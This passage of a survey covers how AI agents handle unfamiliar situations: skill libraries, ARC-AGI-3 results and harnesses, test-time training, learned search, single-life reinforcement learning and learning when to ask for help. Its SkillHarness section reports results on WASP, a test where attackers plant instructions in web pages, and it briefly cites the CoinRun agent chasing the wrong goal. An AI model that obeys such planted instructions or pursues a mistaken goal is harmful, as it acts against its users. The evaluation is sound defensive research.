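| Eight puzzle | 6.5 times fewer | 6.7 times longer | About the same |
| Magic square | 6.6 times fewer | 25 times longer | 4 times slower |

The magic-square program slowed down after storing only five rules, because checking whether a rule applies can take a long time. Suppose a rule's conditions describe a route of ten steps across a grid, and each cell has four neighbours. Soar may have to consider 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible routes to determine whether the rule applies. A count of decisions, like the one for R1-Soar, does not include this work.

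Tambe and colleagues found such rules in only four of several dozen Soar tasks. They limited what a rule can express so that the computation needed to check it grows only in proportion to its length, though this makes some tasks more awkward to describe. Other researchers tried to make learned rules more efficient without this limit, but according to *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, none of their heuristic methods guarantees that using a rule takes less computation than solving the problem again.

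A stored neural policy avoids this problem, because running it takes about the same time in every situation. The agent still has to choose between its policies, and the SkillS robot arm had more trouble learning its hardest task when it had more skills to choose from. RAPid-Learn reduces the work of choosing by considering a policy only when the matching operator fails, but as a result it sometimes picks the wrong policy.

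*CogRec* (2025), a system for recommending products or content, keeps Soar's cycle of impasse, outside help and storage but uses a large language model as the source of answers. Soar handles the ordinary reasoning, and the system consults the model when Soar reaches an impasse. Chunking then turns the model's answer into a permanent rule, so the system need not query the model again in similar cases. This makes errors more harmful than in a system that queries the model every time, because one bad answer can affect every later decision to which the rule applies.

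## Handing the problem to a large pretrained model

Many agents now search a library of stored skills first. If nothing fits, a large pretrained model writes a new plan or program, and the agent stores it if it works. CogRec follows this design, consulting a language model when Soar reaches an impasse.

### Libraries of programs

Voyager, which Wang, Xie and colleagues built for the game Minecraft in 2023, is an early example. For each task, it searched its library for the programs whose descriptions best matched the task and passed them to the language model GPT-4, which wrote a new program that could call them. If the new program failed, Voyager gave the model the error messages and the state of the game so that it could try again. Voyager added programs that worked to its library.

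A corridor robot with this design would search for "open the door", find nothing, and have the model write a program out of low-level motor commands. It could then run that program at every later door, but one success doesn't show when a program is safe to reuse. Chen, Yi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SKILLHARNESS* that an agent working on a website may succeed because of something temporary or unsafe on the page, and a library that stores every success will include these cases. Their system records both what a skill does and when it stops applying.

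### SkillHarness: stored code or a fresh decision

SkillHarness operates websites and desktop programs. Its library contains *macro skills*, which are strategies written in words, and *micro skills*, which are short pieces of code with blanks for details such as a file name. A macro skill lists actions that have worked, the visible sign that each is complete, lessons from past failures, and conditions that must hold before the agent uses the linked code. At each step, the system works as follows:

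1. A language model compares the task and the current screen with the macro skills and picks the relevant ones.
2. A planner chooses one small step and predicts what it will change on the screen. It can name a micro skill for the step, but names none if the screen violates a condition.
3. If the planner named a micro skill, the system fills in the blanks and runs the code. If it can't fill them, it gives the model the skill's label, such as "click submit", as an instruction.
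4. If the planner named no micro skill, the model decides on the action itself.
5. The planner compares the result with its prediction. After repeated failures, the system stops using that piece of code.

The agent starts with these conditions and keeps revising them. The last step resembles RAPid-Learn's check on each operator's effects. To fill the library, the agent spends 30 rounds on each site doing tasks that a model proposes, with priority for kinds of operation the library lacks, such as sorting.

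The WASP test gives the agent web tasks on pages where an attacker has planted instructions. SkillWeaver, the main competitor here, also learns from tasks it proposes itself but stores skills only as code.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | 57.1% | 16.7% |
| SkillWeaver | 77.4% | 9.5% |
| SkillHarness | 79.8% | 1.2% |
| SkillHarness without lessons and conditions | 76.2% | 10.8% |
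| SkillHarness without macro skills | 78.6% | 4.8% |
| SkillHarness without micro skills | 79.8% | 1.2% |

The percentages are consistent with a test of 84 tasks, so the smallest gaps amount to one or two tasks. The effect of the lessons and conditions on attacks is larger, at about eight tasks. Removing the stored code changed nothing, evidently because the model could carry out each step without it once it had the right strategy. The fallback could therefore replace the code entirely, though this comparison did not measure time, which stored code might save.

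The conditions also helped when pages changed. On simulated apps, SkillHarness and SkillWeaver normally completed a similar share of their skill calls, but SkillWeaver's share dropped much further when the researchers added pop-ups or misleading descriptions. The protection is incomplete, because an attack unlike any the agent met while exploring may not violate a recorded condition.

### RoboSkill: exploring inside a task

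Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore, Execute, Evolve*, apply a similar design to robot arms. In their system, RoboSkill, a general-purpose model controls the arm by writing code. They give the example of hammering a tilted nail. A policy trained on upright nails strikes straight down. A general-purpose model without a library has to work out both how to grasp the hammer and which way to swing it, while one with a library reuses the grasp and works out only the direction.

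If the model lacks information, it sets itself a smaller task to obtain it. In one run, the arm failed to grasp a packet of cream cheese, and the model reviewed the attempt and identified the table's height as the unknown. The depth camera's estimate was uncertain, so the model lowered the gripper until it touched the table, recorded a height of about 0.446 metres, and went back to grasping. It can save the code for measuring the table, so its library can also include skills for gathering information.

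The main test used ten simulated tasks, such as putting a cup in a microwave and closing the door. Each model attempted every task from four starting arrangements, with four hours and unlimited resets for each run. The library held a skill for the same task, learned from a different arrangement, and the model could add one or two skills from other tasks. The average times include failed runs.

| Model | First-attempt success, no library | With library | Average time, no library | With library |
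|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.5% | 97.5% | 18.5 min | 17.1 min |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.5% | 52.5% | 94.5 min | 35.9 min |
| Fable 5.1 | 85.0% | 97.5% | 34.8 min | 12.5 min |
| Opus 5 | 60.0% | 80.0% | 80.9 min | 22.3 min |

Given enough time and resets, Astra and Opus 5 completed every run even without a library, while Fable 5.1 completed 97.5% and Sol 82.5%. The library therefore mostly reduced the time and the number of failed attempts. Without it, Sol needed an average of 9.2 attempts per run. Failed attempts matter because a real robot can't reset the world.

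A separate test gave each model a single skill from a different task, so it shows more than these figures do about tasks that no stored skill covers. Sol's first-attempt success rose from 30% to 44%, and its average time fell from 86 to 66 minutes. Opus 5's average time also fell, from 77 to 44 minutes, but its first-attempt success dropped from 60% to 56%. A loosely related skill seems to help a model find a solution faster without reliably improving its first attempt.

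Stored code mattered more here than in SkillHarness, at least for Sol. Sol's first-attempt success fell from 67.5% to 15% when Xie and colleagues removed the code from its skills and kept the written advice. The other three models' success rates changed by at most 2.5 percentage points, though all were faster with the code. Touch sensing cut Astra's average time from 25.4 to 15.9 minutes, perhaps because touch can clarify what is unclear from a camera.

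On a real arm, Astra completed 85.8% of trials without a library and 94.2% with one. It was slow either way. Successful trials at pressing a button averaged 17.7 minutes without a stored skill and 9.1 minutes with one. At pulling a string out of a needle, Astra succeeded in five out of ten trials with the stored skill and seven out of ten without it, but ten trials are too few to show that the skill did harm.

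### When a library makes things worse

Stored skills can lower performance in other settings. In *SkillComposer*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested language models on programming problems with several kinds of skill library. Without skills, a model with 27 billion parameters solved 79.7% of the problems, compared with 66.3% when it had procedures that an earlier method, MemP, extracted from past solutions.

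SkillComposer trains a smaller model to write skills, merge similar ones into a more general skill, and adapt a skill to the current task. Its training examples include only changes that improved the success rate of the model using the skill. With a library built in advance this way, the large model scored 78.0%, slightly below its score without skills. Writing a new skill for each problem and refining it over several attempts raised the score to 83.1%.

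A retrieved skill may not help with a particular problem, either because merging has made it too general or because it came from a different problem and is too specific. The large model could decline to use a retrieved skill, but it evidently did not always recognise an unhelpful one. An agent with a library therefore has to detect when its skills don't apply, just as an agent with learned policies does.

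### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is the clearest test of how a model copes with an unfamiliar situation. It is a set of 135 small games that come with no instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player has to work out what the controls do, what the rules are and how to win. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels add rules and combine them with earlier ones.

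Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed without having seen the game before. It also checked that random play would finish a level no more than about once in 10,000 tries. Tutorial levels can be easier, and in one game random play wins the first level once in 355 tries. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The foundation keeps the rest private and deliberately made them different from the public ones. The scores below come from 55 private games that it uses to test commercial models.

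The scoring rewards a player for needing few actions. If a typical successful human completes a level in h actions and the model needs a, then

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The game's score is an average of the level scores, weighted so that later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5. The score can't exceed the weighted share of levels the model completed.

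Suppose a model completes the first three of five levels, using twice as many actions as humans on each. Its score for the game is 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 10%. At human efficiency it would score 40%. The foundation also stops a model once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level.

The score counts only actions that affect the game, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves. The score therefore measures how much a model has to try before it understands a game. It leaves out the amount of computing used, and testing one model can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

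### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best score was 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. At the time, the foundation compared models with the second-best human on each game. Its revised April paper compares them with a more typical human and reports a top score of 0.50%, by Anthropic's Opus 4.6. A model could score 0.50% by completing only the first of five levels in every game, using about 3.7 times as many actions as a person.

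| Model | Score with the official setup |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

The three middle scores come from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and the score for Opus 5 comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The last comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The same page also gives Astra a score of 99.9% with a different setup. Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. An EconoTimes report of 28 October 2026 still gives the same two scores.

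### Why one model has two scores

The setups differ in their *harness*, the software that passes each screen to the model and each of the model's actions to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning from one action to the next and condenses the older parts of long conversations. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now lists results from both.

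Suppose a model playing the corridor as a game reasons that a red cell may be a door and tries two keys on it, with no effect. With the Standard harness, it loses the reasoning behind those attempts unless it wrote the important parts down. It may then test the same idea again, which uses up actions and lowers the score. Since the model's weights do not change during play, anything it learns about the game has to be in the text it receives at the next step.

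OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had officially got past the first. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* puts Sol's overall score at 38.3% with the two settings, compared with 7.8% officially. The first score is nearly five times the second, but OpenAI's title claims a tripling, so the two scores may not cover the same games.

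For Astra, keeping the record of play mattered more than reasoning at length before each move. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none", the lowest setting. That run had little or no separate reasoning to preserve, so most of the benefit presumably came from keeping the conversation. On cases that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter also used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) and ran about 3.7 times faster than the other harness.

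The lower score is better for comparing models under equal conditions, and the higher one is closer to what an agent built on Astra could do. The foundation objects to harnesses that contain knowledge about the games. One such harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of a public game, but the score stayed at 0% on another game that the harness's designers had not seen. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

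### Systematic search without a language model

Good records had already proved useful in an earlier preview of the benchmark, which had six games and 52 levels. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, entered an agent that has no language model and learns no policy. It divides each screen into single-coloured regions and treats each region as a single click target, which reduces 4,096 possible clicks to a manageable number. It uses size, shape and colour to rank the regions in five tiers by how much they look like buttons. It also ignores the step counter, so it treats screens that differ only in that counter as the same state.

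The agent then builds a map in which each state is a point and each action is an arrow to the state it led to. At every step it follows three rules:

1. If the current state has an untried action in the tiers under consideration, try one at random.
2. Otherwise, take the shortest known route to a state that has one.
3. If no such state is within reach, include the next tier and start again.

The table shows how many levels each agent completed with about 4,000 actions per game. The language-model agent used GPT-4.1 to write code to play the games. Its developers entered it only in the official evaluation on the three private games.

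| Agent | Levels completed in the private games | Levels completed in the public games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 writing code | 5 | Not tested |
| Random actions | 6 | 3 |
| Graph search | 10 | 9 |

In eight-hour runs, the graph search completed a median of 30 of the 52 levels. Its map let the agent return to a promising place and continue from there, which an agent can't do reliably by acting at random or preferring untried actions. When Rudakov and colleagues had the agent prefer untried actions without a map, it did slightly worse on one game than when it chose among the regions at random.

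The agent depends heavily on complete records of the actions it has tried. Because of a bug, the submitted version did not mark actions that reset the game as tried. When the nearest action still recorded as untried was one of these, the agent took it, returned to the start and headed for it again. This version still came third, with 12 private levels completed. After the fix, the agent completed 16.

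Systematic exploration can therefore make up for a lack of understanding when extra actions carry little penalty and the world is small, predictable and fully visible. It struggled on later levels where the number of states grew sharply. It would also do badly under the present scoring. If a person completes a level in 50 actions and a search takes 4,000, the search would earn about 0.016% for that level, and the foundation would have stopped it after roughly 250 actions. Astra's scores, by contrast, require a model to work out the rules from a few well-chosen tests.

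### Exploration in simpler problems

Experiments with simpler choices found similar weaknesses in earlier models. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) had models choose repeatedly among levers with unknown payouts. GPT-4 explored adequately only when its prompt told it to reason step by step and included a summary of the results for each lever. When given the raw history of pulls instead, it tended to neglect the best lever. As with the two harnesses, the model's behavior depended on how the surrounding software kept records.

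Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues tested small models from Google's Gemma 2 family in *LLMs Are Greedy Agents* (2025). The models often settled on the best lever they had tried and left others untried, even when they could explain a sensible rule for exploring. Reinforcement learning on their own written reasoning made them explore more.

A player who settles early can get stuck with the worse option. Suppose one lever pays out 50% of the time and another 60%, and a player tries each once, then always pulls the one with the higher average. There is a 20% chance that the worse lever pays out on its first try and the better one does not. The better lever's average then stays at 0 while the other's stays above 0, so the player never pulls the better lever again.

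These experiments used models much weaker than those at the top of the ARC-AGI-3 table, so they don't show that current models have the same fault. They do suggest checking whether a model has actually tried the alternatives, since it may describe a good strategy without following it.

### Updating the weights during a task

In the methods above, the model's weights stay fixed and it adapts only through its prompt, as in RL². *Test-time training* changes the weights for each task. It had its greatest success on the first ARC benchmark, where a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. A typical method makes extra examples by rotating the pairs or swapping their colours, trains the model on them for a few steps, and has it produce the answer. The method restores the original weights before the next puzzle.

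In 2020, the best entry in the first ARC competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Entries in the 2024 competition reached 53.5% with test-time training. In 2025, the winning team combined test-time training with a large set of artificial puzzles and scored 24% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, using a model with only 4 billion parameters. *ARC-AGI-3* reports these scores, but they don't isolate the effect of test-time training because the entries also differed in their models and training data.

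*The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning* (Akyürek et al., 2024) made a more direct comparison. Models with test-time training were up to six times as accurate as similar models whose weights stayed fixed during the test. Larger models have since scored much higher through reasoning. Opus 5 scores 97.5% on the first benchmark and 90.4% on the second.

Test-time training also needs training data. A grid puzzle comes with solved examples, but the robot at the closed door has no example of a door opening. It could train to predict what each command does, but similar training in METTA helped more with hidden goals than with new families of tasks. The benefit is therefore less certain for interactive problems than for puzzles with solved examples.

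### Learning something new, or wider coverage

Scores may have risen because the models became better at working out unfamiliar rules, or because their training now covers so many kinds of game that few rules are unfamiliar.

The foundation's own paper gives a reason to suspect that models have trained on similar puzzles. It argues that reasoning models do well in fields where they have enough background knowledge and where answers can be checked automatically during training. A developer can have a model invent millions of puzzles like these, solve them and train on the checked solutions. The private puzzles may then resemble ones the model has practised, even if it has never seen them. As evidence that Google's Gemini 3 had trained on ARC puzzles, the paper describes a test in which the model used the benchmark's standard colours for the numbers in a grid, although the prompt didn't include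 them.

ARC Prize nevertheless attributes Opus 5's lead to stronger reasoning. It observed the model translating games into algebra and working out an equation for reflections. It also reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand to track them. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, credits Astra with learning new environments more efficiently, but he does so in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, which is not a neutral setting.

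The Decoder reports that Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness, Guanghan Ning's separate set of private puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. Its Witness score of 43.4 was statistically level with those of two other models. Opus 5 described the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this consistent with training on similar games. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, but the Witness results can't be used to determine what data the company used.

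If a model describes the rules before its first move, that suggests coverage, since it has not yet been able to learn from the results of its actions. A model that only recognised games it already knew should gain little from keeping a record of the current game. The 37-point difference between Astra's two scores suggests instead that Astra gathers information during play and uses it, but the difference doesn't show how far the rules are from those in its training.

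The two explanations are also partly compatible. In the hidden-task view, an agent starts with a range of possible tasks and uses evidence to narrow it down. Wider training extends the range, and better learning narrows it down in fewer steps. VariBAD's agent could learn that the switch was in any of cells 6 to 10, but not that it was in cell 2, because its starting beliefs excluded that cell. A large model could likewise learn very well within a very wide range and still fail outside it. Researchers still disagree about how wide the range is and whether a model can extend it by combining rules it knows into new ones.

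Several experiments could help to separate the explanations:

- *Change the appearance but keep the rules.* An evaluator could recolour a game and swap what its keys do. A model that learns the rules from play should need only a few extra actions, while one that recognises the look of a game should lose much more.
- *Keep the appearance but change a rule.* If red cells have always been doors and now teleport the player, a model that learns should abandon its first idea after one or two surprises.
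- *Combine familiar rules in unfamiliar ways.* Scores should fall steeply with unfamiliarity if a model depends on coverage. This was the pattern for Opus 5 on Witness, but one game is little to go on.
- *Erase the record partway through a game.* The drop in performance would measure how much of the model's skill came from that game.

A single score on any of these tests would not give a clear answer. An evaluator would also need games that developers have never seen in any form, and each round of testing through a company's servers risks exposing the games.

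### Whether one network can contain its own fallback

In the systems above, the fallback is separate from the skills. When the skill library returns nothing, a planner passes the problem to a model. A large network might instead contain both the skills and the fallback, as quick habits for familiar cases and a general search procedure for the rest. No experiment described here settles whether current models work this way, so the discussion below relies on argument.

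In this debate, *general-purpose search* means a process that can take any of a wide range of goals and return a plan for reaching it. The argument that networks will learn it starts from the claim that training favours compact solutions. Suppose a network must direct a robot between any two of 100 rooms. It could store the best first move for each of the 9,900 pairs of start and goal, or it could store one map and one procedure for finding routes. The map and procedure take less space, and the network can reuse the procedure for smaller problems, such as reaching a doorway on the way to the goal.

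Efficient search also needs rules of thumb, but these tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. Straight-line distance, for example, is a useful guide for most journeys across a city, whatever the destination. A network could find such rules by first solving an easier version of a problem, such as a maze without its walls. It could then apply the same rules to goals it had never pursued.

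The main objection is that training does not reward a program for being short. A network of fixed size can do only a fixed amount of computation per pass, and search uses a lot of it. Finding a route through 100 rooms could mean examining most of them before every move. The network might do better if it used that computation for many quick rules that fit the situations in training. On this view, search should appear mainly where there are no shortcuts to learn, as in randomly generated mazes.

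Part of this disagreement is about what "search" means. The objection is strongest against a process that lists many candidate plans and compares them, which people rarely do. Someone who needs groceries checks when they are free, picks a shop near where they will be, and fills in the details later. A network might plan in a similar way, without the computation needed to compare thousands of complete plans.

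*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* accepts that quick rules often perform as well as explicit optimisation and run much faster. But quick rules fit the environments that produced them, so the essay argues that an agent also needs something more general if it moves between many complex environments and sometimes lands in one it has never encountered. This more general part would be a fallback inside the same system, but its usefulness doesn't show that training produces it.

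The objection about computing is weaker for language models that write out their reasoning, because they can use many passes on one problem and keep intermediate results in text. A single pass no longer has to contain the whole search. A model could answer a familiar question quickly and work through an unfamiliar one at length. Each step then depends partly on what the model has already written, so a harness that discards the text also loses the part of the search that happened there.

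High scores can't show whether a network is searching, because a large enough set of quick rules could produce the same moves. A more direct test would be to find the part of the network that represents its goal, change it, and see whether the network plans just as well for the new goal. Even a network that passed this test could have learned the wrong goal. If the CoinRun agent had contained a perfect search procedure, it would still have looked for the best route to the right-hand wall rather than to the coin.

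## Retreating to familiar states or asking for help

The agents in RoboSkill and RAPid-Learn could start again after a failure, but a robot searching a damaged building may get only one attempt, and a fall down the stairs would end it. An agent in that situation can be cautious by returning to states that its skills cover or by letting somebody more capable take over.

### One attempt without resets

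*You Only Live Once* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses the term *single-life reinforcement learning* for the problem of completing a task in a single attempt. The agent starts with records of its experience in a related environment, then gets one long trial in a changed environment, without resets or human help. The trial ends when the agent completes the task. The task and reward stay the same, but the starting position or the dynamics may differ. Because the agent only has to succeed once, it doesn't need to learn a policy that could repeat the task. ROAM, which switches between whole skills, works in the same setting.

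The definition assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake, so a single life can include thousands of failures. It does not cover mistakes that the agent cannot recover from, such as the fall down the stairs.

Agents trained with methods built for repeated episodes get stuck in this setting because those methods rely on resets. In ordinary training, an agent that wanders off returns to the start when the episode ends, but in a single life it has to find its own way back. Its action values are unreliable far from the earlier data, and if the only reward comes at the end of the task, it gets little evidence to correct them. Chen and colleagues plotted the path of an agent that just kept training and found that it drifted through unfamiliar states and did not recover.

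Their method, QWALE (Q-weighted adversarial learning), adds a reward for returning to useful familiar states. It works as follows:

1. The agent takes an action and stores the result.
2. It trains a classifier to distinguish states in its earlier records from states it has visited in this life. Each earlier state has a weight of e^(Q − b), where Q is its action value in the old environment and b is the value of the agent's present situation.
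3. The classifier estimates q, the probability that the present state comes from the earlier records.
4. The agent adds a bonus to the task's reward r, giving r − log(1 − q).
5. It updates its policy using old and new experience, then returns to step 1.

The weights draw the agent towards states near success rather than towards every state it has seen. Chen and colleagues scale the values between 0 and 1, so a state with value 0.9 counts about twice as much as one with value 0.2 (e^0.7 is about 2.01).

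The classifier also discourages the agent from staying in one state. Suppose a state with a weight of 1 makes up 2% of the earlier records and 2% of the new experience. An ideal classifier gives it a q of 0.5, and the agent gets a bonus of 0.69. If the agent stays there until the state makes up 18% of its new experience, q falls to 2/(2 + 18), or 0.1, and the bonus drops to 0.11.

### How well returning works

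Chen and colleagues tested QWALE on four simulated tasks, each with a change that the earlier data did not include:

- A gripper had to move a mug to a target, but the mug started in a new place.
- A point had to travel 100 units to the right in a new wind. The point could move at most 1 unit per step in each direction, and the wind pushed it sideways by 0.8 to 0.9 units and back by 0.2.
- A two-legged running robot met ten hurdles on a track that used to be clear.
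- A robot arm had to close both a microwave and a cabinet, having previously closed one while the other was already shut.

Each method had ten runs per task, each with up to 200,000 steps. The table gives the number of successful runs, with the average number of steps in brackets, counting a failed run as 200,000 steps. GAIL, an imitation method, uses a similar classifier but gives all earlier states equal weight.

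| Task | Further training only | With an exploration bonus | GAIL | QWALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 7 (124,000) | 7 (95,000) | 8 (83,000) | 9 (44,000) |
| Wind | 1 (198,000) | 1 (184,000) | 5 (101,000) | 8 (61,000) |
| Hurdles | 5 (129,000) | 3 (158,000) | 7 (99,000) | 10 (74,000) |
| Kitchen | 6 (113,000) | 4 (133,000) | 6 (111,000) | 8 (80,000) |

QWALE succeeded in 35 of its 40 runs, compared with 26 for GAIL and 19 for further training alone. The exploration bonus from a random target network helped on the mug task but reduced successes on two other tasks. With ten runs, any single comparison is very uncertain. On the mug task, the standard error of QWALE's average was about 25,000 steps. A version of GAIL that also classified actions had a lower median than QWALE on that task (2,400 steps against 8,900), but it failed in three runs while QWALE failed in one.

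Earlier training can also be a handicap. In the wind, an agent that started from scratch succeeded in eight of ten runs, while an agent that continued from its old policy succeeded in one. QWALE matched the fresh agent's success rate in about half as many steps. But the fresh agent never succeeded on the hurdles.

### Goals in new territory

Returning to familiar states is the wrong aim if the agent has to go somewhere new. The kitchen task suited QWALE because the successful earlier runs ended with both the microwave and the cabinet closed, so a familiar, valuable state was also the new goal. If somebody moves the corridor robot's light into a side room that the robot has never entered, an ideal classifier gives every state in that room a q of 0, so the robot earns no bonus for going there. The bonus instead draws the robot back to the cell where the light used to be, because that is the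 most valuable familiar state.

At the closed door, the bonus steers the robot toward the familiar, valuable cells on the other side, but the robot still has to discover how the handle works. All four tests kept the old reward and the same kind of state description. Chen and colleagues expect exploration to matter more if the reward changes.

### Learning when to hand over control

If exploring is too risky, the agent can ask for help. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) call this decision problem Learning to Yield and Request Control (YRC). A novice that has mastered its training tasks now faces different ones, alongside an expert who can do them. At every step, a coordination policy decides which of the two controls the novice's body, including when the novice takes control back. The designer has to develop this policy without access to the expert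 or the new tasks. The policy can use the novice's internal calculations but not the expert's.

Each step under the expert's control reduces the total reward by α times the expert's average reward per step. Suppose the expert earns 10 over 100 steps before this penalty, the novice earns 4 alone, and α is 0.5. Each expert step then subtracts 0.05, so the expert ends with 10 − 5 = 5 if it controls every step. If 20 expert steps at the difficult moments raise the reward to 9, the pair ends with 9 − 1 = 8. YRC-Bench, the benchmark built around this problem, combines scores over several values of α because users will differ in how heavily they want to penalize help.

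The study covers 19 environments: three grid worlds from MiniGrid, 11 Procgen games and five robot-arm tasks from CLIPort. The test versions have larger grids, harder levels, or objects with new shapes and colours. The experts are reinforcement learners trained on the test tasks, except in CLIPort, where they follow hand-written rules.

Danesh and colleagues compared 23 ways of producing a coordination policy, including several versions of some methods. The simplest always used the expert, always used the novice, or chose between them by coin toss. Another asked the expert for help at random, with a fixed probability that had been tuned. Others asked when the novice's confidence in its action fell below a threshold, or when an anomaly detector called Deep SVDD flagged the situation.

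The researchers tuned the thresholds and probabilities without the expert by simulating the setup on the training tasks. They used a deliberately under-trained novice in place of the novice and the fully trained novice in place of the expert. To choose a suitable under-trained novice, a designer must know roughly how badly the real novice will do on the new tasks. The researchers excluded environments where they could not produce a suitable one, so the results may be better than a designer could expect elsewhere.

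No method was best in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking for help at random beat more sophisticated methods in several environments, which fits the result of Trinh and colleagues on the misplaced coin. Methods based on the novice's confidence clearly outperformed Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector, in ten environments. That comparison may be unfair to Deep SVDD, because the paper's appendix describes a rule that hands over control when the anomaly score is low, the reverse of the rule in the main text.

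Danesh and colleagues approximated the best possible rule by training coordination policies directly on the test tasks with the expert present. Ordinary methods nearly matched these policies in three environments, including a grid world with a gap in a strip of lava, but fell well short on the robot-arm tasks. In box packing, even the weakest of the specially trained policies scored 0.83, while the best ordinary method scored 0.73. On the other four arm tasks, the specially trained policies led by at least 21% to 40%.

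Better tuning would not close most of this gap. When the researchers chose thresholds using the real test conditions, performance hardly changed except in two games. Replacing the candidate policies with the specially trained ones helped substantially in ten environments. The researchers conclude that simple threshold rules are too restrictive. But the specially trained policies were also trained with the expert on the test tasks, so part of their advantage may come from information that no designer would have in advance.

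### Asking where outcomes vary

HULA (Human-in-the-loop Uncertainty-aware Learning Agent) is the agent by Singi and colleagues that asks for help when the variance of its return, M − Q², is high. Like the YRC policies, it trains without an expert. To learn M, the average squared return, it uses the fact that the return is the present reward r plus γ times the return from the next state, R′. Squaring this gives

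r² + 2γrR′ + γ²R′²

The agent replaces R′ with its estimate of Q for the next state and R′² with its estimate of M there. (The paper prints the middle term without the r.)

Suppose the next state leads to a return of 1 or 0 with equal probability, so the variance of the return is 0.25. If the agent is certain to move into that state and γ = 0.9, the variance one step earlier is 0.81 × 0.25, or about 0.20. The score therefore rises as the agent approaches the risky moment, and with a high threshold the agent may call the expert only at the last step.

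HULA was compared with an agent that could call the expert as an extra action during training, with a penalty for doing so. That agent made about 70,000 calls while learning, which would be impractical with a human expert, whereas HULA made none. On a map with traps, the two agents earned similar returns for the same number of calls. On a partly visible map, HULA did better when it could make more than two and up to eight calls.

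The other agent did better on a map with a risky shortcut. It had learned that help would be available, so it headed for the shortcut and called the expert there. HULA had learned to act alone, so it took the longer route. But a designer can change how often HULA asks for help by adjusting its threshold, whereas the other agent must be retrained whenever the penalty for asking changes. That agent did not learn to finish the shortcut map with exactly two calls under any penalty the researchers tried.

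These experts were unusually helpful because, on the two fully visible maps, every action they chose worked as intended, even though the floor was slippery for the agent. A person advising a robot on a slippery floor could not stop it from slipping when it followed the advice.

### Caution without a list of dangers

An agent cannot identify a new danger from the variance in familiar outcomes. Mohammedalamen and colleagues tested whether an agent could work out a cautious response to novelty when nobody had labelled any state as dangerous or any action as safe. Their k-of-N method plans for the worst reward predictions. In the clothing test, asking for help was easy to identify as the cautious choice because it always gave the same small reward.

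In a harder version, the agent had to name a digit from 0 to 9 and could not ask for help. The reward for naming digit a was a + 1 if correct and −(a + 2)/9 if wrong. A guess of "0" could win 1 or lose 0.22, while a guess of "9" could win 10 or lose 1.22. If all digits are equally likely, every guess has the same average reward of −0.1, so the only advantage of a low number is a smaller possible loss. Agents trained with k = 1 chose lower numbers for clothing images than agents that did not guard against bad cases. The k = 1 agents still named ordinary digits correctly nearly every time.

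Another version brought back the help action but made its reward depend on a signal in the input. The reward for asking was 0.05 when the signal showed that help was available and -1.22 when it was not. When shown clothing, the cautious agents often asked for help if it was available, but otherwise they almost never asked and chose low numbers instead.

The last test was a driving game. The agent earned 1 for each space it moved forward, lost 2 for each space of ditch it drove over, and lost twice the car's speed for hitting an obstacle. During training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches beside the road. When they later appeared on the road, ordinary agents almost always drove at full speed, while the more cautious ones slowed down and hit fewer obstacles. None of the agents had hit an obstacle on the road during training, but some of their reward predictors still predicted a penalty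 for it. The more cautious agents planned for bad cases, so they gave weight to those predictions.

This kind of caution depends on the agent having learned the safe option's reward well. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues added noise to the rewards and trained the predictors on only 1% of the digit images, the cautious settings no longer made the agent ask for help more often, because the predictors had not yet learned that asking gave a small, steady reward. With 10% of the images, the cautious settings increased requests for help again, and the effect was stronger than with all of the images.

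The method also assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the world and is unsure only about rewards. This was true in the driving game, where the agent always knew where the car would go, but it isn't true for a driver on an icy road or for the corridor robot when its model contains no doors. The method needs a separate entry for each state, so it would have to use approximations in larger problems.

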